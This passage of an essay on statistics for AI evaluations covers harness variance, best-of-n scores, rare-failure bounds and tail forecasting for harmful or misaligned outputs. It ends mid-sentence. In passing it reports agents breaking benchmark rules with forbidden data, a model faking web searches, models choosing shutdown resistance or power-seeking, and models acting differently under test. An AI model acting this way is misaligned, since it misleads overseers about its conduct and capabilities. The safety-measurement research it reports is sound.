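Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the harness with that of running the same one again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, a typical repeat run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a typical change of harness. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. Four of the models also attempted a set of 445 tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, Liu and Han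 could rule out a difference of more than 5 points on this set.

They did find large effects in a few pairings. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. The likely reason is a limit on the length of each response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 OpenCode attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is not a statistically significant difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

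These findings are consistent if mature harnesses give similar results except when one is incompatible with a particular model or benchmark. The bare adapter in *Claw-SWE-Bench* is an extreme case. It required the model to write its changes in an exact text format, where a wrong line number could invalidate the whole answer. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly, and the adapter then wrote the changes in that format.

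More tasks don't remove this uncertainty. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks by splitting the variation in results into parts. Reliability, in their sense, is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being compared. For a ranking of models, its upper limit as the number of tasks grows is

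σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n)

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and n is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed two-thirds. Fixed combinations of model and harness had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, but for the models themselves the range was 0.15 to 0.84. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the latter by at most about 0.10.

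Hardy and colleagues assume that harness effects are normal on the log-odds scale. The nine benchmarks they took from one leaderboard have two or three harnesses each, far too few to test that assumption.

### A few large choices

Suppose a model scores 30%, 32% and 60% in three set-ups. The mean is 41% and the sample standard deviation is 17 points. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation peaks at 41%, nine points from the nearest result, and 57% of its probability lies between 32% and 60%, where there are no results.

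A mixture distribution, which is sampled by first drawing a set-up and then drawing a score from that set-up's own distribution, describes the results better than the normal curve. If each set-up is equally likely and its runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability of a score between 35% and 55% is 2.6%, compared with 44% under the normal curve. More runs of each set-up would estimate the three averages more precisely but wouldn't fill the gap between them.

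The central limit theorem doesn't justify a normal model of these scores, because one choice in the set-up accounts for most of the variance. The effects of many small changes in wording might add up to something close to normal, but the effect of a faulty adapter or a missing tool won't. The maximum entropy argument doesn't apply either, because the evaluator knows which set-up produced each score, not just the mean and standard deviation.

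The mean also depends on which set-ups the evaluator happened to try. Adding three minor variants of the weaker ones, each scoring 31%, lowers the mean from 41% to 36%, although the model is no less capable. A mean is useful for predicting a typical user's result if the evaluator weights each set-up by how often people use it. For judging what a determined user could reach, the 60% matters most, because such a user will compare set-ups and keep the best one. Even 60% may be too low, since there may be a better set-up than the three tested.

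Taking the highest score can overstate a model's performance. If ten set-ups are equally good and the evaluator runs each once, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above the true average. Scoring the winning set-up on fresh runs removes this bias. Epoch AI warns that adapting the harness to each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark and makes models harder to compare. It suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the leading products to measure the limits of what models can do.

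### The best of n tries

How much a determined user gains from more attempts depends on the upper tail. The largest of n independent values is usually close to the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. For a standard normal distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the largest value is roughly

√(2 ln n)

For a distribution with a power-law tail, P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, the largest value is roughly

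n^(1/α)

The expected largest value is a constant multiple of this when n is large and α is greater than 1. The table compares a normal distribution with a power law with α = 3, which has a finite variance. The figures are expected distances of the best result above the mean, in standard deviations:

| Number of tries | Normal | Power law, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
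| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 32 |

The normal and the power law give nearly the same figure for ten tries. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in tries more than doubles the power law's figure but adds less and less to the normal's.

A benchmark score can't keep growing at the power-law rate in the last column, because it has a maximum. With a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the ceiling of 100% is 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the power law's expected best would pass it after about 370 tries. Power-law growth can continue much longer for quantities without a fixed maximum, such as the factor by which an agent speeds up a program. For a bounded score, it is more useful to track the distance between the best of n tries and the ceiling. If the probability that a single try lands within a small distance d of the ceiling is proportional to d^β, the remaining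 distance shrinks roughly like n^(−1/β). For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average remaining distance is 1/(n + 1).

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the gain from keeping the best of several programs. They first rejected those that broke the rules, then picked the best by its score on data the agents could use, and finally scored that program on hidden data:

| Attempts | Median score of the program kept | Gain over one attempt | Gain predicted by a normal model |
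|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0081 | 0.0088 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.0114 | 0.0121 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0136 | 0.0160 |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 0.0107, the median for a pairing. The normal model slightly overstates the gain, so the upper tail of the rule-following runs seems thinner than a normal distribution's, at least up to ten attempts.

The results change if nobody checks whether runs followed the rules. Besides the five runs that trained on forbidden data, five others used information from the batch of flights they had to score. These ten runs included the seven highest scores among all 312. Someone who drew ten runs at random and kept the one with the highest score would have at least a 20% chance of keeping a run that broke the rules. With 100 draws, the chance is at least 90%. A curve fitted to ordinary runs can't predict the best of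 many attempts if the best results come from a different kind of run.

### Power laws in repeated attempts

For right-or-wrong tasks, the best of k attempts is a success if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task with probability p per attempt fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Yet when researchers averaged over many tasks, they found a much slower decline. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this finding, which came from earlier work called *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024). If S(k) is the average success rate over all tasks after k attempts, then

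−ln S(k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

for positive constants a and b. When S(k) is close to 1, −ln S(k) is nearly equal to the average failure rate 1 − S(k), so the failure rate follows the same power law.

The explanation lies in the hardest tasks. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across tasks. The average failure rate after k attempts is

1 − S(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only tasks with small p contribute much, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero f(p) is approximately C · p^(b − 1), for some constant C. Then

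1 − S(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b − 1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The integral is the same one that produced Student's t distribution from normal distributions with an uncertain variance. Here, a mixture of exponential declines produces a power law. After k attempts the model has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k, and the share of tasks with p below 1/k is itself proportional to k^(−b).

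Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b requires the density of success probabilities to be proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. They call such a distribution heavy-tailed, although a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The number of attempts needed for a first success can have a heavy tail, and its expected value is infinite if b is 1 or less, even when the model can solve every task eventually.

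They checked the argument on Pythia, a family of small open models, with 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average over problems followed a power law. The same pattern held for most models in data on repeated attempts to get past safety training. The exception was a version of Llama 3, where attempts succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget. Without prompts of extremely low success probability, its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

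The mean and variance of the success probabilities don't determine what happens after many attempts. Consider three benchmarks on which the success probabilities all have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.015:

- **Some impossible tasks.** The model can never solve 60% of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.25.
- **No very hard tasks.** The model solves about 70% of the tasks with probability 0.02 and the rest with probability 0.2875.
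- **Many tasks near zero.** The probabilities follow a beta distribution with density proportional to p^(−1/2) · (1 − p)^(7/2), so b is 1/2.

The average success rates are:

| Attempts per task | Some impossible tasks | No very hard tasks | Many tasks near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 37.7% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 90.7% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |

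The first two rows must agree, because the success rate after one attempt depends only on the mean and the rate after two depends only on the mean and variance. Later rows also depend on the average cube and higher powers of the success probability. The third benchmark has the highest success rate after ten attempts, but the second overtakes it by 100. A normal model with the same mean and variance would not help, because it gives 21% of the tasks a success probability below zero.

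To forecast the success rate for large k, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the number of successes on each task and calculate the power law from it. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a straight line to the logarithms of −ln S(k) and k. Their method includes tasks with no successes but relies on the assumed distribution to estimate how far below the sampling limit their probabilities lie. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts will fail 100 attempts in a row 90% of the time, and those results look the same as for a task it can never solve.

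## Rare failures

Suppose a model gives a dangerous response to one query in 10,000. If an evaluator records each failure as 1 and each success as 0, the results have a mean of p = 0.0001 and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.01. A failure is therefore about 100 standard deviations above the mean. The kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, or about 10,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of a value at least that high would be about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴, while the true probability is 10⁻⁴. As with any pass-or-fail result, the true probability equals Cantelli's bound, which is the highest probability of a value at least that far above the mean for any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

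Each query either fails or doesn't, so the failure rate determines the whole distribution, and the difficulty is estimating that rate. If one query in 10,000 fails, a test of 1,000 queries will contain no failures about 90% of the time. The relative error of an estimated rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed, so measuring this rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures and a million queries.

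### No failures in n trials

A test with no failures, like a perfect benchmark score, gives a normal interval of zero width. An exact method instead looks for the failure rates that would make a clean result unlikely. At a rate of p, n independent trials contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

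This is the rule of three, which gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided exact interval splits the 5% between its two ends, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n. Drug regulators require the rule when a trial has found no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. The review dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

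If a model has no failures in 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.299%. The test is therefore compatible with anything from no failures to about 3,000 in a million similar queries. Lowering the limit to one failure per million queries would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

To estimate the expected number of failures rather than an upper limit, an evaluator must also assume which failure rates were plausible before the test. The same result, 0 failures in 1,000 queries, gives different estimates under different assumptions. If all rates from 0 to 100% were equally plausible, the expected number is 998 failures per million queries. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, gives about 500. If each tenfold range of rates between one in a million and 1 was equally plausible, the expected number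 is about 158.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks, which use hostile prompts to try to draw out harmful responses. The table shows how often a model would pass a test with no failures. The 520-prompt column matches AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 was the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

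| | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit after a clean result | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Chance of a clean result if the rate is 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| If the rate is 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| If the rate is 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.01% |
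| If the rate is 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. A benchmark can be informative about common failures even if it is nearly worthless for rare ones. A clean result on 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence, but it favours a rate of 0.005% over one of 0.01% by a factor of only 1.03.

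Better elicitation can help more than extra prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. But evaluators have to measure the 90% on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a figure. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the campaign would be less informative than this calculation suggests.

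### Four failures in 10,000

A few observed failures give the normal interval some width but don't make it reliable. If a model fails on 4 of 10,000 independent queries, the estimated rate is 400 per million and the standard error is 200 per million. The 95% intervals are:

| Method | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|
| Normal | 8 to 792 |
| Wilson | 156 to 1,028 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 109 to 1,024 |

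The normal interval is too low at both ends. If the true rate were at the lower end, 8 per million, a test of 10,000 queries would produce four or more failures less than twice in a million attempts, so that rate is far less plausible than the interval implies. At the upper end, 792 per million, the test would produce four or fewer failures about 10% of the time, when a 95% interval should allow only 2.5%. The error at the upper end is more serious for a safety decision because it excludes higher failure rates that are still consistent with the data.

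*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit of an exact interval is often zero for rare harmful outputs, because a nonzero limit requires at least one observed failure. An evaluator who sees no failures can put an upper limit on the rate but cannot show that the risk exists.

### A few dangerous queries

The same average failure rate can describe different situations. Suppose that in one deployment every query has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. In another, one query in 5,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail. Both have an average rate of 1 in 10,000, and if the evaluator samples one response to each of many randomly chosen queries, the number of failures has the same distribution in both. But a user who finds a dangerous query in the second deployment will get a harmful response on about every other attempt, while a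 user of the first would need about 10,000 attempts on average.

Sampling several responses per query can separate these cases, but the responses no longer count as independent trials. Suppose 1% of queries are dangerous, meaning they always produce a failure, and an evaluator collects ten responses to each of 100 queries. The chance that the test includes no dangerous queries is 37%, compared with 0.004% if the 1,000 responses came from 1,000 different queries. If the test finds no failures, the upper limit on the share of dangerous queries is therefore about 3/100, not 3/1,000.

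Published results sometimes leave it unclear how often individual responses are harmful. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, whose model card reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases about half the responses were harmful. An exact interval for the share of prompts that produce harmful responses runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The published numbers are not enough to calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

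The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that one sampled output to it shows a given behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often small safety-trained models respond harmfully to 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They compared a single response, made by always choosing the likeliest next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled responses:

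| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request that looks safe after one response may just have a low elicitation probability, and that probability also depends on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the most effective rewording. That is the highest of 25 estimates, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but testing only the original wording would not have revealed the higher risk.

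The risk can also be described by the number of responses it takes for a prompt to produce an unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) aims to predict a lower limit for this number that holds for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. According to the paper, some prompts have a probability near one in a million of producing an unsafe response. A test that samples ten responses to such a prompt would find an unsafe one only about once in 100,000 tests.

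### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the normal distribution directly on this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries to forecast the highest probabilities among tens of thousands, and compared a normal model fitted to the whole sample with a method that uses only its ten riskiest queries.

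Both methods begin by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any real value. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, 1% gives −1.53, 50% gives 0.37 and 99% gives 4.60. Any forecast on this scale converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, which prevents the impossible values that the normal model predicted for failure rates near zero.

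The normal model fits a normal distribution to the scores, using their sample mean and standard deviation, and calculates the expected maximum of n draws from it. Jones and colleagues call this the log-normal method, because −ln p has a log-normal distribution when ψ is normal. They chose it as a simple baseline and did not appeal to entropy, but the maximum-entropy argument would lead to the same distribution, given the same mean and standard deviation.

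The rival, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, ignores the bulk of the scores. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S = 1/n. Extending the line to that point gives

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

In terms of probabilities, −ln p is then proportional to n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks as a power of the number of queries n, and the highest elicitation probability p rises towards 1.

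In a made-up example, the scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and both methods agree on the score that one query in 100 exceeds. Beyond that point, the two methods diverge, because the fitted line rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, while the normal model's scores rise by a smaller amount each time.

| Forecast | Normal model | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
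| Elicitation probability that one query in 10,000 exceeds | 0.14% | 0.41% |
| Elicitation probability that one query in a million exceeds | 0.80% | 4.9% |
| How many queries have an elicitation probability above 10% | 1 in 3.8 trillion | 1 in 7.8 million |

The forecasts for the worst query in a million differ by a factor of six, but the forecasts of how often a query passes the 10% threshold differ by a factor of about 500,000. This is because a small shift in the score corresponds to a huge change in frequency in a thin tail.

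### What the comparison found

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers measured the elicitation probabilities in two Claude models and their base models. In most tests they used the probability of one specific answer, or of a key word within it, because this can be computed from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. They fitted each method to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

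A second set of tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The table gives the average absolute error of the forecasts in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Normal model |
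|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability, sets of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

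Neither method was precise in the first test. The normal model's error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250, and the other method's error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. The gap was much wider for the share of queries above a threshold, as in the made-up example. For that share, the normal model was typically wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000, and the other method by a factor of six or seven.

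The normal model also tended to err in the more dangerous direction. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability for dangerous information in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the second method leans towards overestimates. On single multiple-choice questions, the normal model underestimated in more than 88% of cases and the second method in about 24%.

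When the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the normal model's error for the share above a threshold rose from 3.3 to 4.0, while the other method's error fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Extra queries improve the estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but that doesn't help if these two numbers don't describe the tail well.

The two methods did about equally well in some cases. With only 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 to forecast, the normal model's error for the highest elicitation probability was 2.10, compared with 2.15 for the other method. In a sample that small, the ten highest scores make up the top tenth, which may be too broad to represent the extreme tail. Results were also close when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten multiple-choice questions. The normal model had a larger error in powers of ten but a smaller average error in the probability itself (0.06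 compared with 0.07).

The specific-answer tests miss other wordings of the same harmful information, so the researchers also sampled 100 to 500 full responses to each of 10,000 queries. The average error of the ten-highest method was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that repeated the highest probability in the evaluation set. They could not fit the normal model to these data because too many queries had no harmful responses and therefore no usable score.

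The forecasts covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, and often less. Deployed models answer billions of queries, which would require extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change the kind of query they send or when attackers adapt to the model's responses.

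### What extreme value theory supports

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample are distributed. If n draws are independent, all of them are at most x with probability (1 − S(x))ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nS(x)) when S(x) is small. Suppose the tail is exponential, so that S(x) = e^(−(x − c)/β) for some constants c and β. Then the probability that the maximum is at most x is approximately

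exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ = c + β ln n

This is the Gumbel distribution. The field's central theorem, by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, is that if suitably rescaled maxima converge to a distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One arises from power-law tails, one from certain tails that end at a finite maximum, and the Gumbel from many tails in between.

The largest of many normal draws also approaches a Gumbel distribution. For a standard normal distribution, moving from a high value u to u + t/u multiplies the tail probability by about e^(−t), so the tail looks exponential over a short range. Over a longer range it gets steeper, so each further tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less to the largest one. A straight line fitted to the top of a normal sample would therefore overestimate values far beyond the data.

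Both methods in the comparison thus assume tails from the Gumbel family. The normal model did worse because it used the bulk of the queries to predict the most dangerous ones, not because it belonged to the wrong family. The results don't establish that −ln p follows a power law in the number of queries. A straight line was a useful approximation over the tested range, but a slowly bending curve could look much the same. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel by an analogy with the way language models' prediction errors fall during training, which makes it a plausible starting point but doesn't prove it.

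Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when the line fails. The line holds only if ln S stays nearly straight out to the size of the deployment and the evaluation set contains the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores. If a dangerous kind makes up 0.3% of queries, an evaluation set of 44 will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the ordinary queries, but a deployment of 900 will usually include some dangerous ones.

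One test applied the forecast to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The forecast tended to overestimate in the earlier experiments, but evaluators can't count on that as a safety margin elsewhere.

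Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned small models so that the line fitted to a few queries would predict the worst result among many. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of about three. Developers would need to check such a model with other tests, since training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

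### Making failures common enough to measure

Forecasts of this kind need the elicitation probability of each evaluation query, and measuring a small one by ordinary sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from a more dangerous version of the model and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of response x under the original model and R(x) its probability under the altered one. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the elicitation probability equals

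the average of h(x) · P(x)/R(x) over responses from the altered model

A harmful response that the altered model produces 2,000 times as often as the original counts as only 1/2,000 of a failure.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully with probability 1 in 10,000 and the altered one with probability 20%. An ordinary sample of 500 responses would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. The altered model would give about 100 harmful responses in 500, and if they all had the same weight, the estimate would have a relative error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million responses to reach the same error. Real weights vary a lot, so the actual reduction in sample size is far smaller. Angell and colleagues report estimates that agree with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

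The altered model is the original with a direction added to or removed from its internal activations. This direction separates refusing from complying. Blending the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switching back to the original after the first few tokens, limits the mismatch between the two. Blending also ensures that the altered model can produce every response the original can, which the formula requires.

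The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary responses per query. By the rule of three, finding no harmful responses in a sample of that size only shows that the probability of one is below about 0.03%. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, so the check provides little evidence about their accuracy.

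They also used the estimates to predict the worst risk among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. The split seems to have placed rewordings of the same request in both groups, which would make the prediction easier than for entirely new requests. If no evaluated query exceeds τ, the observed F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero, so a forecast beyond the data still needs an assumption about the tail.

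*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses the related problem of whether fine-tuning has made a rare failure rarer. Two thousand runs per model typically show no failures before or after fine-tuning. The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token scores until failures become common. It then picks a reversal strength at which the failure rate has not yet levelled off and extrapolates back to the original rates. The result depends on that extrapolation being right.

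### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's responses. It measures how often randomly generated prompts cause extreme behaviour, such as a response of more than 20,000 tokens. Each prompt begins as 200 normally distributed random numbers, which a fixed formula converts into 40 tokens using a second language model.

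The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it began with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, those above 878 tokens. It then made small random changes to these prompts, accepting only changes that kept the response above that length, until it had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of the new responses exceeded 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth in the next round exceeded 8,118. In the final round, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is

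0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The staged method took 3,700 evaluations. Ordinary sampling of 3,700 prompts would find only one such response on average, giving a relative error of about 90%. The staged method's relative error is at best about 17%, and higher in practice because the altered prompts resemble one another.

Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four settings and found good agreement, but they do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer events. The estimates also depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of an extremely repetitive response was 5.0% with one helper model and 0.09% with another. Random strings of tokens are unlike ordinary queries, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often users will see a failure.

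### Simulating a deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often a new model will fail in real use. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast failure rate for the new model's deployment.

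The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

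The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average log loss was no lower. It was more useful when rates changed substantially, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 such categories.

The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. An interval based only on the number of simulated conversations wouldn't cover an error like this. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error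 in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The method assumes that future conversations will resemble recent ones and that the checking model detects misbehaviour. Rates drifted during each release, often by more than they changed from one release to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Researchers without access to private conversations can use public ones, but the estimates are less accurate. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

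A large simulation can still miss the rarest failures. A catastrophic response that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for the bias afterwards. This would apply importance sampling to queries instead of responses. It still would not reveal a failure that depends on a new tool or ability that none of the old conversations call for.

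## Checking a normal assumption and choosing another

An evaluator with a series of results can check whether a normal model fits them, but only within the range of those results. Decisions about safeguards often depend on values outside that range.

Suppose a model's run scores follow a normal distribution, except that one run in 1,000 collapses to a very low score. The probability that a series of n runs contains no collapse is 0.999ⁿ, which is 98% for 20 runs and 82% for 200. Without a collapse, the scores are an ordinary normal sample, which passes a normality test at the 5% level 95% of the time. A series without a collapse therefore favours "collapses never happen" over "one run in 1,000 collapses" by a factor of only 1.02 for 20 runs and 1.22 for 200. An evaluator needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

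A fat-tailed distribution can pass for a thin-tailed one more easily than the reverse, which Taleb calls the masquerade problem. A result 20 standard deviations from the mean rules out thin tails, but no sample can prove that the tails are thin. Ruling out thin tails this way still requires a reliable standard deviation from elsewhere, or a lot of data. If the standard deviation comes from the same sample, the limit in the first section means that a result can be 20 standard deviations from the mean only if the sample has at least 402 results.

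### Quantile plots, kurtosis and thresholds

A quantile plot compares the sorted results with those expected from a normal distribution. The analyst plots the i-th smallest of n results against the value that a standard normal quantity falls below with probability (i − ½)/n. Normal data lie close to a straight line. If the tails are heavier than normal, the lowest results fall below the line and the highest rise above it. With 20 results, the outermost points correspond to 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, and with 200 results to 2.81, so neither plot can test the normal assumption at five standard deviations. The outermost points also vary the most from sample to sample. The largest of 20 normal draws has a standard deviation about half that of a single draw, so the ends of the plot often bend by chance.

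Sample kurtosis has a ceiling. De Michele and De Bartolo (2025), in *Skewness-Kurtosis*, give the known limit for n results:

(n² − 3n + 3)/(n − 1)

A sample's kurtosis is highest when all its values but one are equal. This maximum is 8.1 for ten results and 18 for 20. Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9, so the sample kurtosis of ten runs from it is always too low. De Michele and De Bartolo also warn that for power-law tails with an exponent below 4, the true kurtosis doesn't exist and sample values can mislead. The t distributions that Bailey fitted to scientific measurements all have exponents below 4.

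A third approach is to fit only the results above a high threshold. For many distributions, the amount y by which a result exceeds the threshold approximately satisfies

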